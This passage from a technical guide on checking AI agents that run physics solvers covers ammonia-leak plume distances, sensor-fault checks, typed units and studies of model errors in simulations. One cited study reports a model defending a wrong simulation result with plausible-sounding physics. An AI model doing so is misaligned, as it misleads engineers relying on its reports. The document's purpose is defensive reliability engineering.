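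They also tested six models on one such experiment, Urban 2000 in Salt Lake City. Researchers released a tracer gas near street level in 18 one-hour trials and measured it on seven arcs, from 156 m to about 6 km away. Two of the models typically underestimated the concentrations by more than a factor of three. One was AERMOD, the US Environmental Protection Agency's plume model, which is usually used for chimney stacks. The researchers who tested the models had developed most of the others, and they noted that AERMOD needed more test runs for a source among buildings. Modellers now have looser limits for cities: FAC2 above 0.3, fractional bias within ±0.67 and NMSE below 6.

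### The domain of validity

Validation supports a model only under conditions similar to those of the tests. In its training module *VVUQ Intro Module Part 3 Validation* (2025), ASME describes a validation domain made up of the individual points where someone has compared the model with measurements. Engineers decide from these points how far the domain of validity extends, and should write it down in a form that the harness can check:

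| Condition | The plume program is valid for | The ammonia leak |
|---|---|---|
| Downwind distance | 100 m to 10 km | 89 m, slightly outside |
| Terrain | Open country, with the open-country coefficients | Inside |
| Release | A steady leak at ground level | Inside |
| Averaging time | 30 to 60 minutes | Inside |
| Density of the cloud | About the same as air | Inside only if the ammonia escapes as a gas at about air temperature |

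A list of ranges can still be misleading. If the field trials covered light winds at night and strong winds by day, a strong wind at night falls within the ranges for both wind speed and time of day, even though no trial combined the two. Engineers need to list such gaps separately.

The last row of the table is the most important for ammonia, which many sites store as a liquid under pressure. When the liquid escapes, some of it boils immediately and the rest breaks up into droplets, which chill the surrounding air as they evaporate. Ammonia vapour is lighter than air, but this cold mixture of air, vapour and droplets can be heavier, in which case it sinks and spreads along the ground. The plume formula has no term for this because it assumes the gas simply drifts with the wind. A cold, dense ammonia cloud is therefore outside the program's domain of validity, whatever distance the program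 returns. The harness can't determine from a leak rate of 50 g/s whether the ammonia is escaping as a gas or a liquid, so the tool call has to specify which.

Models for such clouds exist, and a large exercise tested them between 2021 and 2024. *Pressure-Liquefied Ammonia Jet Dispersion* (Gant, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compares 27 sets of results from 21 teams with measurements from the Desert Tortoise and FLADIS series of ammonia releases in the 1980s and 1990s. At any given distance, the predicted concentrations spread over up to one or two orders of magnitude around the measurements. Most models met the usual acceptance limits when given appropriate inputs, and no type of model was clearly better than the others. The exercise therefore doesn't show how badly the plume formula would do on a dense cloud. The formula is excluded because it leaves out the physics of such clouds.

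More surprisingly, teams using the same model mostly got different answers. According to ADMLC's *Jack Rabbit III*, the exercise's page on the website of a UK committee for dispersion modelling, five teams ran versions of the commercial program PHAST. The coordinators also had to calculate special source conditions for models that can't represent droplets. Experts given the same description of the trials still set up their programs differently, so validating a solver provides little evidence of how well an agent will use it.

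### When the agent writes the solver

If an agent writes a new solver for each request, all of the verification and validation must be repeated, so it matters how much of that work software can do.

Language models are fairly good at writing such programs but not yet consistent. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 33 tasks from a first graduate course on the finite element method, which calculates how structures deform by dividing them into small pieces. Gemini 3 Pro did best at writing the programs, solving 30 tasks at least once in five attempts but only 26 every time. The models also had to write tests that would accept a correct program and reject known faulty ones. GPT-5 did best at this, with an average success rate of 73.8 per cent. Newer models would probably score higher on both. Still, an agent that misunderstands a problem when writing its program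 may repeat the mistake in its tests.

One way around this is for a human expert to write the tests first. Sharma and Raman (2025), in *Chain of Unit-Physics*, did this for a program that calculates how long a hot mixture of hydrogen and air takes to ignite. Their tests check that:

- the fractions of all the chemical species add up to 1;
- pressure, density and temperature obey the gas law;
- every quantity stays within physical bounds;
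- the amount of nitrogen, which takes no part in the reaction, doesn't change;
- the units are consistent.

A group of agents wrote candidate programs, ran them against these tests and revised them. Four of five runs produced working programs, usually after five or six rounds, and their results differed from those of an expert's program by 0.003 per cent on average. Five commercial systems from 2025, including Codex and Claude Code, failed at the same task without the tests.

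Some of their failures would have been hard to notice. One program caught the error message for an impossible gas state and continued with zeros in place of the real values. A smaller open model wrote a program that ran without errors but defined ignition as a temperature rise of 100 degrees, not the quantity the researchers had asked for. Conservation tests alone would not catch that mistake, because mass and energy can balance while the program reports the wrong quantity. Engineers also need at least one test of the reported number itself.

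Tolerances should also allow for rounding error. Sharma and Raman require the species fractions to sum to 1 within 10⁻¹⁶, which is smaller than the gap between 1 and the nearest other number that double-precision arithmetic can represent. A correct program could fail this test through rounding alone. Their evidence comes from a single task, so the success rate for other kinds of solver is unknown.

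Yang (2026), in *A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation*, automated more of the procedure and tested it in 12 scientific fields. A language model first turns the request into a specification with the equations, boundary conditions and required accuracy. Before any solver runs, the Judge Agent checks the units, the completeness of the conditions and whether the problem has a single stable solution that the chosen numerical method will approach. After the run, it checks conservation laws, symmetry and physical bounds. The table gives the number of silent errors in 134 test cases:

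| Checks in use | Silent errors | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56 | 42% |
| Checks before the run | 8 | 6% |
| Checks before and after the run | 2 | 1.5% |

The best evidence comes from 72 of these cases, which 12 outside scientists submitted from their own research. The system solved 89 per cent of them with the Judge and 53 per cent without it. Of the eight cases it failed to solve with the Judge, only one produced a wrong answer. In the others, the Judge rejected the problem or the computer ran out of memory.

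Both final silent errors occurred at bifurcations, points where a tiny change in conditions switches the solution to a different form. For example, a column under a growing load stays straight until it suddenly buckles to one side. The Judge examines a problem only at the given conditions, so it can't detect a nearby bifurcation, which is worrying for an agent that reports safe loads.

The 1.5 per cent figure also needs caution. Yang designed the checks on 12 of the 134 cases and works for the company that develops the system, as the paper discloses. Two errors in 134 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 5 per cent, and even 1.5 per cent is 15 times the rate of dangerous errors that the ammonia site tolerates. The error bounds hold only if the specification is right, and the language model wrote wrong equations for four of 20 requests that Yang designed to cause trouble. The paper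 reports in one place that the Judge caught all four and in another that it caught three quarters.

The Judge mostly automates verification. In the 72 outside cases, an answer counted as correct if it agreed with the scientist's own solution, which may itself be a simulation. For a field calculation, engineers would still have to validate the program against measurements. The system is also too slow for the ammonia crew, who need an answer in five minutes, because it took a median of 11 minutes to get from the problem to a first checked result.

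A generated program can reproduce past records and still be wrong about new conditions, so matching the records is not enough reason to accept it. *Reproducing History Is Not Enough* (Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues, 2026) tested this on simulators of loan applications, a pharmacy, factory production and a computer cluster. In the loan records, every applicant took exactly one day to fill in a form. A model wrote a simulator that ignored the recorded times and always used one day, and it reproduced the history perfectly. When the researchers tested what would happen if an applicant finished in one second, the simulator still used one day, so its result was a day late.

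Sixty-two programs written by two Claude models gave 277 wrong answers to such what-if questions. Checking each program against the historical records removed only 70 of them. Most of the wrong answers followed changes to a setting that had never varied in those records. The researchers then added Vouch, a tool that changes the kind of input the question is about and checks that the output responds as the stated rules require. Vouch let through 5 wrong answers and still released answers to 80 per cent of the questions.

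Vouch rejected 7 per cent of the correct answers. When the researchers added one worker to each of the loan and pharmacy processes, every program for those processes failed the history check and Vouch released nothing. Nearly all of Vouch's advantage over the history check came from one of the three systems that generated programs. The simulated processes followed exact written rules, so the results are little evidence of how Vouch would perform on physics problems.

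The same failure could easily happen with a plume program. Suppose an agent writes one and checks it against last year's leaks, which all happened under overcast skies in stability class D. The program could ignore the stability class and still match every record. On a clear night with a wind of 2 m/s, when the air is in class F, it would return a distance of 128 m, while the standard class F coefficients give about 350 m. An engineer can catch this error without measurements by changing only the stability class, from D to F, and checking that the distance increases.

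## Checking the live sensor readings

The wind speed that reaches the plume program can be wrong because the sensor is faulty. *Tureis* (2026), a paper on smart-home devices, divides sensor faults into fail-stop and non-fail-stop. A fail-stop fault shuts the sensor down, so its value goes missing and the harness can notice at once. A sensor with a non-fail-stop fault keeps sending numbers, but they are wrong. Common examples are outliers, spikes, constant values, heavy noise and slow drift. Errors can also occur between the sensor and the agent, for instance when a logger attaches the wrong unit or a database returns an old value.

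The harness should test every reading with ordinary code before the model sees it. If a reading fails, the harness should withhold the value and tell the model why.

### Eight checks in order

The table shows the checks for a wind sensor that sends one reading a minute, with a random error of 0.3 m/s (one standard deviation). The limits are illustrative.

| Check | What the code does | Limit for the wind sensor |
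|---|---|---|
| 1. Identity and unit | Looks up the channel in a site register and converts the value to the solver's unit | Mast beside the tank, 10 m high, unit as registered |
| 2. Timestamp and age | Subtracts the time of measurement from the current time | At most 2 minutes old, and not in the future |
| 3. Physical range | Compares the value with fixed bounds | 0.5 to 40 m/s |
| 4. Rate of change | Compares the value with the previous one | At most 5 m/s in a minute |
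| 5. Stuck values | Counts identical readings in a row | Fewer than 10 |
| 6. Calibration status | Reads the calibration date and any maintenance flag | Calibrated in the past 12 months, not under maintenance |
| 7. Redundant sensors | Compares two instruments that measure the same quantity | At most 1.3 m/s apart |
| 8. Prediction | Compares the value with an independent estimate | Normalised residual between −3 and 3 |

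The order of the checks matters because code can't compare a reading with a range in metres per second until the reading's unit is known, or calculate a rate of change without reliable timestamps.

Engineers record each channel's instrument, position, height and unit in a file called the register. Position and height matter because an anemometer on a roof usually measures a stronger wind than there is near a ground-level leak, and a stronger wind gives a shorter calculated hazard distance.

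The age check needs the time of measurement. Some gateways instead stamp a value with the time they forwarded it, so an hour-old reading can look fresh. A timestamp in the future usually comes from a clock error or the wrong time zone. The harness should reject that reading too, because its real age is unknown.

The lower wind limit of 0.5 m/s is mainly for the solver. The plume formula divides by the wind speed, so the calculated distance grows without bound as the wind speed approaches zero. A reading of zero could mean calm air or a seized anemometer, and the formula gives no usable answer in either case.

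How long a reading should stay the same before the check flags it as stuck depends on how much the quantity normally varies and how finely the instrument resolves it. Ten identical wind readings in a row are suspicious, but a large tank could easily stay at the same temperature for an hour.

Drift is harder to catch because the value changes too slowly for the rate check and stays within the allowed range. A recent calibration date limits how long a sensor can have been drifting, though it doesn't prove that the sensor is accurate. The direction of the drift also matters. A cup anemometer with worn bearings turns too slowly, which lengthens the calculated stay-out distance, while a gas meter that has lost sensitivity makes the air look cleaner than it is.

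A second sensor can reveal drift directly. If both anemometers have a random error of 0.3 m/s, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.3 × √2, or 0.42 m/s. Three times that is the 1.3 m/s in the table. Comparing two sensors can reveal a fault but not which sensor has it. With three, the code can take the median, which a single faulty sensor can't move far.

*OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) includes a fault that shows why the second sensor should be independent. Its simulated chemical reactor normally runs at 3.0 bar, and in one scenario the pressure sensor reads 1.2 bar too low. The controller responds by holding gas back until the sensor shows 3.0 bar again. The reading would then look normal, but the real pressure would be 4.2 bar. The simulated plant is protected because its safety interlocks don't use the faulty sensor, and the first of them acts at 4.0 bar. However,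 these interlocks use the exact simulated pressure, while a real plant would depend on another sensor with faults of its own.

### Testing a reading against a prediction

The last check compares the reading with a value from elsewhere, such as a weather forecast or a physical model. The measured value minus the predicted one is called the residual. Dividing it by its expected spread gives a normalised residual, so that engineers can use the same threshold for wind, temperature and pressure:

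z = (measured − predicted) / √(σ_sensor² + σ_prediction²)

Suppose the forecast for the ammonia site has a standard deviation of 1.0 m/s. Together with the sensor's 0.3 m/s, the expected spread is √(1.0² + 0.3²), or 1.04 m/s. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the choice of threshold has these effects:

| Threshold for z, in either direction | False alarms per healthy reading | False alarms at one reading a minute | Wind error with an even chance of detection |
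|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6% (1 in 22) | 66 a day | 2.1 m/s |
| 3 | 0.27% (1 in 370) | 4 a day | 3.1 m/s |
| 4 | 0.006% (1 in 16,000) | 1 every 11 days | 4.2 m/s |

The site allows the agent to pass at most 1 request in 10 to the duty engineer, which helps to choose between the thresholds. If each request uses five sensor channels, false alarms alone would stop 21 per cent of requests at a threshold of 2 and 1.3 per cent at a threshold of 3.

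Real errors rarely follow a normal distribution exactly, and large ones tend to be more common than the formula implies. Engineers should therefore run the test on several months of good readings and count the false alarms. Forecast errors last for hours, so false alarms come in clusters, and repeating the test a minute later adds little information.

A formula that compares sensor readings with predictions has to include the prediction error. *An AI-Driven Thermal-Fluid Testbed for Advanced Small Modular Reactors* (Lim, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an electrically heated rig that imitates a reactor's cooling loops, and a digital twin that predicts the rig's readings. In one test, the twin's temperatures were wrong by 3.15 K on average, while the rig's thermocouples are accurate to 1 K. A check that allowed only for the thermocouples' error would have flagged many healthy sensors.

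Hasan, Ghanta and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticTwin*, measured how well residuals reveal faults in real weather data. They took eight months of temperature, dew point and humidity readings from a station in Jena, Germany, and added four types of fault: spikes, drift, stuck values and replayed old data. They trained classifiers on the measured values, the predictions and the residuals instead of using a fixed threshold. The best classifier, a small neural network, found 95 per cent of the faulty readings when there was one fault at a time and 90 per cent when there were several, with almost no false alarms. A random forest found 79 and 72 per cent. The classifiers were trained on the same four types of fault, so unfamiliar ones would probably be harder to find.

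Their twin makes its predictions partly from the station's own past readings, so a slow drift in those readings could pull the prediction along with it. A forecast from an outside weather service doesn't have this problem.

### Two faults in the wind reading

In the ammonia example, suppose the anemometer measures in miles per hour. A reading of 9 mph is 4.0 m/s, which gives the correct distance of 89 m. If the harness passes the reading to the plume program as 9 m/s, the calculated distance drops to about 59 m. The actual concentration there would be about 360 ppm, more than twice the limit.

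In the other fault, the sensor feed stops and the database keeps returning the last reading. Suppose this happens on an overcast afternoon, with a wind of 4 m/s and the air in stability class D. By night the sky has cleared, the wind has dropped to 2 m/s and the air is in class F. The correct distance is now about 355 m, but the agent still reports 89 m. According to the plume formula, people at 89 m would be breathing about 2,300 ppm, twice the life-threatening one-hour AEGL-3 value.

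Suppose the forecast is right in both cases, 4 m/s for the afternoon and 2 m/s for the night. The checks then give these results:

| Check | 9 mph taken as 9 m/s | Afternoon reading used at night |
|---|---|---|
| Identity and unit | Caught, if the register has the right unit | Missed |
| Timestamp and age | Missed | Caught, if the timestamp is the time of measurement |
| Physical range | Missed | Missed |
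| Rate of change | Missed | Missed |
| Stuck values | Missed | Caught, if the database repeats the value as new readings |
| Calibration status | Missed | Missed |
| Redundant sensors | Caught, unless both have the same wrong unit | Caught, unless both use the same feed |
| Prediction | Caught (z = 4.8) | Missed (z = 1.9) |

The range check misses both faults because 9 m/s and 4 m/s are ordinary wind speeds. If the register itself has the wrong unit, a second anemometer set up by the same technician may well have the same error, so the forecast is the best remaining check.

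Comparing with the forecast is much less useful for catching the old reading. A difference of 2 m/s is small compared with the usual forecast error, and a threshold of 3 would catch it only about one time in seven, so the age check has to catch it instead. Most of the difference between 89 m and 355 m comes from the change of stability class, so the cloud data used to determine the class need an age limit as well as the wind data.

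A model given timestamps may still misjudge whether a reading is too old. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 models in conversations where the model had already looked something up. After a pause, the user asked a question that the model could answer from the earlier result or by calling the tool again. The study scored the model's choices against human annotators' preferences, on a scale where guessing gives 50 per cent. Even with timestamps on every message, no model scored above 65 per cent.

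A general reminder to consider elapsed time had little or no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini a lot but did little for most of the other models. The Qwen3 models included a timestamp in their written reasoning in fewer than 4 per cent of cases, so they seem to have mostly ignored the timestamps.

Those models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer agents still have related problems. *STT-Arena* (2026) lists acting on an outdated state as a dominant failure in tasks where conditions change. In a set of difficult episodes in *When Does Memory Help?* (2026), the notes retrieved for the agent included the latest correct value 55 times, and the agent acted on it 30 times. *Words to World* (2026) found that agents built on Codex and Claude Code often scheduled actions in a simulated home but did not have the home in the required state at the deadline. None of these tasks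 involved gas leaks, and future models may do better. But code can easily subtract one timestamp from another, so there is little reason to leave that to a model.

### A methane-monitoring system in the field

The methane system from Yan and colleagues shows how such rules work in practice. It runs on a single workstation, with Llama 3.1 8B interpreting requests and a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model handling harder text. A user can ask it to plan a survey, or upload a file of methane readings with positions and times and ask where the leak is. Conventional code does the calculations:

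1. It finds the methane column in the file, works out the unit and estimates the background concentration from the lower readings.
2. It obtains the wind and derives the stability class from the wind speed, time of day and other weather data.
3. It tries many possible source positions. For each one it finds the leak rate that best fits the readings, and it keeps the position with the smallest weighted error.
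4. It labels the result as high, medium or low validity, depending for example on how well the plume fits and how many readings were elevated.

The researchers tested it at wastewater plants, landfills, and oil and gas sites.

| Task | Cases | Success rate | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpret the request | 50 | 92% | Right workflow and all parameters |
| Choose the methane column and unit | 10 | 90% | Right column, with ppm and parts per billion (ppb) handled correctly |
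| Choose the source of weather data | 10 | 100% | Right choice between user, weather service, fitted wind and fallback |
| Distinguish one leak from several | 8 | 87.5% | Right classification |
| Label the validity | 10 | 80% | Label matched the actual type of error |
| Handle missing wind data | 30 | 100% | Used the weather service, or the default if the time was missing |
| Predict where to measure | 10 | 90% | Covered the area where methane was likely |
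| Locate the leak | 15 | 73.3% | Found the highest reading, with the source less than 5 m off |
| Estimate the leak rate and plume | 20 | 85% | Physically meaningful and consistent with a manual calculation |
| Write the report | 20 | 95% | Editable, meaningful and as requested |

The number of cases is small, and even 30 successes out of 30 are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10 per cent. At wastewater plants, where buildings disturb the wind, the system located only half of the leaks. Most of the errors in leak rate came from a wrong stability class. A fixed rule assigns that class, so moving a decision from the model into code doesn't guarantee that it will be right.

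If the median methane value in the file is below 100, the code treats the numbers as ppm, unless the column name or other metadata indicate ppb. This usually works because outdoor air contains about 2 ppm of methane, or 2,000 ppb, and 100 is far from both. In one of the published examples, the highest reading was 665 ppm but the average was 10 ppm, so the median was well below 100.

The rule is most likely to fail near a large leak. A short file recorded right beside the source could have a median of 150 ppm. Without a unit label, the code would read this as 150 ppb and underestimate the concentration a thousandfold. The one failure in the unit test was a short file with very high values and no unit. The code could also make the opposite error. A file that lists only the increase above background might have a median of 50 ppb, which the code would read as 50 ppm.

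For methane, a range check would catch the more dangerous of these errors, because outdoor air always contains more than 150 ppb. Ammonia has no such natural minimum. Under the same rule, a file of readings around the 160 ppm limit would be read as around 160 ppb and look harmless. A safety system should therefore reject a value without a unit rather than infer the unit from the value's size.

For the wind, the system uses the user's own values if there are any, then a weather service, and finally what Yan and colleagues call "predefined fallback parameters". Each source has risks. One of the example requests gives the wind in miles per hour and others use metres per second, so a mistake like the one at the ammonia site could enter with the request. A weather service may miss local conditions, which spoiled one of the plume reconstructions in the paper. If the leak's position is known, the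 system can also work out the wind by fitting the plume to the methane readings, but that wind can't then be used to check those readings independently.

The fallback values are the riskiest choice. The paper gives no figures for them, and the perfect score for missing wind data doesn't measure how close the default was to the real wind, only whether the system applied it when it should have. Results based on fallback values get a lower validity label, which may be enough for a methane survey, where someone can measure again the next day.

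No single default wind speed and stability class would meet the requirement for the ammonia crew in all weather. A default of 4 m/s and class D would give 89 m on a night when 355 m is correct. A cautious default of 2 m/s and class F would give 355 m on an overcast afternoon when 89 m is correct, far beyond the 50 per cent overestimate that the site allows. Without a valid wind reading, the agent should therefore pass the request to the duty engineer.

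### Readings that look safe one at a time

A situation can be dangerous even when its sensor readings pass every check. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment* (Iqbal, 2026) tested whether models notice this. Its 60 invented scenarios include readings such as carbon monoxide, dust, heat and noise, with a limit supplied for each. Five models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek, Kimi and Llama 3.1 8B) answered each scenario three times in each of two prompt formats, for a total of 1,800 calls.

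In 20 scenarios a single reading was over its limit, and the models scored between 0.975 and 1 for recognising it. In another 20, several readings were high but none was over. For chemicals with similar effects, occupational hygienists add up each concentration C as a fraction of its limit L:

E = C₁/L₁ + C₂/L₂ + … + Cₙ/Lₙ

In one scenario, four pollutants were each at 80 to 82 per cent of the benchmark's limits. Those fractions add up to 3.2, and a total above 1 is a reason for concern. The models typically listed every sensor as within its safe range and concluded that the air was safe. They scored only 0 to 0.21 for judging whether precautions were needed.

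The scoring exaggerates the problem, though it's hard to tell by how much. Answers lost credit for that judgement if they put the verdict and its justification in separate sentences. The same models scored only 0.02 to 0.24 on this question when a single reading was over its limit, even though they had just recognised that it was. The scores for recommended actions also vary more between models than the headline result does. DeepSeek averaged 0.59 on the combined scenarios, so it often recommended suitable precautions, while the other four scored between 0 and 0.17.

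An error in the scoring program casts further doubt on the figures. Gemini nearly always repeated the question before answering, and the program mistook words in the question for the answer. Correcting this changed Gemini's score for comparing readings with limits in the combined scenarios from 1 to 0. All five models have low scores on that comparison, even though Iqbal read the answers and found that the models correctly judged each sensor's reading to be within its limit. Some of the expected answers are also debatable, because the formula is meant for substances with similar effects, and carbon monoxide and dust harm the body in different ways.

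Iqbal did not test newer models. The closest evidence on them is Alhazmi's *Bounded Supervisory Autonomy With Large Reasoning Models for Abnormal Situation Management* (2026), in which models including Claude Sonnet-5 supervised a simulated chemical plant from a text summary of its measurements. At first, the summary listed the target for product composition next to the measured value. In three runs with a new target and no other disturbance, Sonnet-5 did nothing about a gap of 13.6 percentage points between the two. Alhazmi then had code calculate the gap and add it to the summary. With this change, the model acted in all three runs and the gap fell to 0.2 points.

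The same remedy would suit combined exposure, although that experiment involved no sensor faults or toxic exposure. If the crew's meter shows 100 ppm of ammonia, or 0.63 of the limit, and another irritant gas is at half its limit, the harness can add the two fractions to get 1.13 and raise the alarm itself.

Models can sometimes recognise faulty readings without such help. Lim and colleagues gave GPT-4o the live measurements from their reactor rig together with the twin's predictions. When they injected impossible data, such as negative flow rates and temperature inversions, the model flagged the readings and warned the operator. They don't report how many faults they tried or how many the model missed, so its detection rate is unknown. Ordinary code can also reject a negative flow rate with a single comparison.

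The one exchange they print in full probably contains a labelling error. It lists "gauge pressure" of about 100 kPa at the top of two loops. Gauge pressure is the pressure above that of the atmosphere, so the loops would be at about twice atmospheric pressure, yet the rig is designed to run close to atmospheric pressure. The numbers are more likely absolute pressures. GPT-4o remarked only that the pressures were slightly higher than expected. If a site register had recorded the type of pressure for each channel, code could have checked the label against it.

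Models may also disregard a correct reading when a person contradicts it. Zhang, Qin and Chen (2026), in *Authority Inversion in LLM-Mediated Ubiquitous Systems*, gave four open models motion-sensor data that indicated one activity and a user's statement that indicated another. The models, including the largest at 35 billion parameters, followed the user in 88.8 to 100 per cent of these conflicts. The sensor data were rows of raw acceleration figures, and the effect weakened when the data were easier to interpret, so models would probably be less likely to disregard a plainly labelled wind speed.

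The designers should still decide in advance what happens when the crew and the anemometer disagree. A crew member who says the wind has dropped may be right, as on the night with the old reading. The harness can treat the remark as a conflicting reading from a second sensor and withhold the distance until someone finds out which is correct.

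## Checking what the agent sends to the solver

Even with a correct wind reading, the agent can set up the wrong calculation, because it chooses the program and fills in the arguments. The solver computes an accurate answer to whatever problem it receives, so the harness should check the whole tool call before the solver runs.

### Five kinds of set-up error

The correct distance for the ammonia leak is 89 m. The table shows the distance the agent would report after each of five kinds of error. One concerns a boundary condition, a rule for the edge of the modelled region. In the plume formula, the rule is that the ground reflects the gas.

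| Error | Example | Reported distance |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | The agent runs the plume program for a cold, dense cloud | 89 m, which doesn't apply to such a cloud |
| Missing or invented argument | The crew gave no leak rate, so the agent makes up 10 g/s | 39 m |
| Wrong unit | The agent enters the limit of 160 ppm as 160 mg/m³ | 74 m |
| Wrong boundary condition | The agent picks the free-air formula, which has no reflection from the ground | 62 m |
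| A valid case that nobody requested | The agent uses the 10-minute limit instead of the one-hour limit | 76 m |

If the agent leaves out a required argument or makes up an argument name, most programs stop with an error message. Any of the errors in the table could occur without triggering such a message.

In *False Summit and Silent Drift*, Chiang and He (2026) describe a project in which a researcher with no experience of fluid simulation used GPT and Claude models to simulate graphene growing on copper foil in a tube furnace. They sorted the models' mistakes into eight categories. Seven are faults in the simulation: geometry, missing physics, arguments the program doesn't accept, the form of the equations, units and parameters, numerical stability, and links between modules. In the eighth, the model defends a wrong result with plausible physics. The categories come from one person's work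 on one problem, so other projects could well produce other kinds of error.

Repairs can also introduce errors. *Reliability by Architecture* (Taverniers, Darve and Tchelepi, 2026) describes an agent that sets up simulations of underground carbon dioxide storage. During development, regenerating an input file to remove some warnings also removed the event that drove the calculation, and the simulator exited without taking any time steps. The harness should repeat all its checks after every correction.

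### Why a run that finishes proves little

A solver usually stops early only if it can't read its input or can't find a solution, so a run can finish even when the inputs describe the wrong problem.

*Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (Gerstmayr, Weyrer and colleagues, 2026) reports how often this happens. The researchers asked 34 models to write simulations of mechanical systems, such as pendulums and simple vehicles, from written descriptions. Each model received 50 tasks, each with 20 random sets of parameters, which made 1,000 tests per model. The researchers then compared the calculated motion with that from an expert's simulation.

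| Model | Simulation finished | Parts connected correctly | Motion matched the expert's | Passed every check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.7% | 99.2% | 96.1% | 91.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.9% | 98.2% | 91.5% | 86.0% |
| Eight best open-weight models (average) | 90.1% | 88.6% | 77.5% | 73.0% |

For the eight open-weight models, about 17 per cent of the simulations finished but failed some other check. Not all of these were physically wrong, because a model also failed if it had overlooked a necessary component when choosing from a list beforehand. Judged on motion alone, 12.6 per cent of the open-weight models' simulations finished with a wrong result, compared with 3.6 per cent for Claude Opus 4.8. Newer models may do better, but 3.6 per cent is 36 times the rate of dangerous errors allowed at the ammonia site. The researchers also copied the solver settings from the expert's file,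 so the models could not get those wrong.

Most of the faulty simulations had the right parts in the right arrangement but the wrong numbers. Across five open-weight models, the most common errors were in the positions of attachment points, masses and inertia, and the properties of joints and springs, at about 19 per cent each. Letting the models reason before answering cut the average number of errors per model from 214 to 123, but it used up to 21 times as many tokens, and two of the five models passed fewer tests overall.

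Checking conservation laws doesn't reveal such errors either. Taverniers and colleagues asked for an injection of 2 kg of carbon dioxide per second for 1,460 days, followed by monitoring without injection until day 3,650. The generated input files instead specified injection at 5 or 10 kg/s that never stopped. The simulator's mass balance was correct every time, because the stored mass grew by exactly the amount injected.

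In the graphene project, the error was in the speed of the gas entering the tube. The correct value follows from the flow rate, which was 100.5 standard cubic centimetres per minute (the volume the gas would fill at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure):

1. At the inlet, the gas is at 300 K and about 1/950 of atmospheric pressure, so it expands to roughly 1,750 cm³ per second.
2. The tube has a cross-section of 5.07 cm².
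3. Dividing the flow by the cross-section gives 345 cm/s, or 3.45 m/s.

GPT entered 14.6 m/s. The same calculation gives that value at the furnace temperature of 1,273 K, so the model may have used the wrong temperature. The researcher's check for this stage was that the speed at the centre of the tube should be twice the inlet speed. This holds for any inlet speed, so the wrong value passed. It remained in the simulation for thirteen more prompts, until the researcher found it in the final stage. Repeating the three-step calculation would have revealed the error immediately.

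### Giving every number a unit and a type

The agent can make a similar error with the ammonia limit. If it enters 160 ppm as 160 mg/m³, the plume program solves for the distance at which σy σz equals 50 / (π × 4 × 0.160), or 24.9 m², and returns 74 m. The actual concentration there is about 230 ppm. The distance is 17 per cent too short, which exceeds the site's tolerance of 5 per cent.

A range check can't catch this. The one-hour limits for ammonia are equivalent to 111 mg/m³ for AEGL-2 and 766 mg/m³ for AEGL-3, so any sensible range for a limit in mg/m³ includes 160. The distance of 74 m looks ordinary too.

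Typed arguments can catch it. A typed argument carries its unit and the kind of quantity it represents, so that software can't treat it as a bare number. For the ammonia limit, this works as follows:

1. The harness keeps a table of exposure limits, in which the entry for AEGL-2 at 60 minutes is "160 ppm" and not "160".
2. The plume program declares that it needs a mass concentration, in grams per cubic metre.
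3. Before the call, the harness compares the two. Parts per million is a ratio of volumes and has no dimension, whereas grams per cubic metre is a mass divided by a volume, so the harness blocks the call.
4. A conversion function for ammonia turns the 160 ppm into 111 mg/m³.
5. The types now match, and the program returns 89 m.

Comparing dimensions in this way is called a dimensional check. Engineers can also apply it to the formula itself. Dividing a leak rate in g/s by a wind speed in m/s and by two lengths in metres gives g/m³, as it should. If a programmer left out σz, the result would be in g/m² and the check would fail.

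The method only works if the unit label is right. If the model writes the wrong unit in the tool call, as in "160 mg/m³", the types match and the check misses the error. The agent should send only the name of the limit, here "AEGL-2, 60 minutes", and the harness should look up the number and its unit.

Dimensional checks also can't distinguish between quantities with the same dimensions. The wind speed and the speed of the gas leaving the fitting are both in metres per second, so designers should give them separate types. A correct dimension doesn't guarantee the right size either. In the graphene project, Claude used 12 kg/mol as the molar mass of carbon instead of 12 g/mol. Both are a mass per mole, but the value Claude used is a thousand times too large.

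Range checks are useful for errors of that size. No element has a molar mass near 12 kg/mol, so even a very wide range would exclude it. The ranges should be as narrow as the site allows. If the largest fitting can leak at most 400 g/s, the harness should reject 5,000 g/s, even though a ruptured tank elsewhere could release that much. Range checks can't replace unit types, though, because they are most likely to miss errors of less than about a factor of two, like the one in the ammonia limit.

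### Converting units in only one place

When several programs can convert a value, they may all skip the conversion, or two may both do it. If no program converts the ammonia limit of 160 ppm, the distance is 74 m. If the harness converts it to 111 mg/m³ and the plume program then converts 111 as if it were in ppm, the limit becomes 78 mg/m³ and the distance 108 m. The longer distance is safe and within the site's tolerance, so a test that checks only for dangerous answers would miss the fault.

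Skipping the conversion from ppm to mg/m³ and applying it twice cause opposite errors, and the gas determines which one is dangerous. One ppm of chlorine is 2.9 mg/m³, so skipping the conversion makes the distance too long and converting twice makes it too short. For ammonia, a lighter gas, one ppm is 0.7 mg/m³ and the effects are reversed. Engineers who test with only one gas could easily conclude that a conversion fault is harmless.

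*Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository* (Yuan and Ramanathan, 2026) reports much larger errors of this kind. The system it describes reads experimental limits from figures in published papers and drafts additions to a public collection for experts to review. Papers plot the same limit as different quantities, such as a coupling strength, its square or a decay rate. At first, the model that read the figures was allowed to convert the values itself. Some values were then converted twice and others not at all, which put otherwise correct readings off by about eight orders of magnitude.

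They introduced three rules:

1. Every part of the system must state which quantity it is returning, so that no later part has to guess from the size of the numbers.
2. The model that reads a figure returns the values exactly as plotted.
3. All conversions come from a single list that people have reviewed.

The software also has to compare the whole description of a quantity. An earlier version only looked for familiar symbols, so it accepted descriptions of other quantities, such as a decay width, if they contained the symbol for a coupling. The software now sends quantities that aren't on the list to a person.

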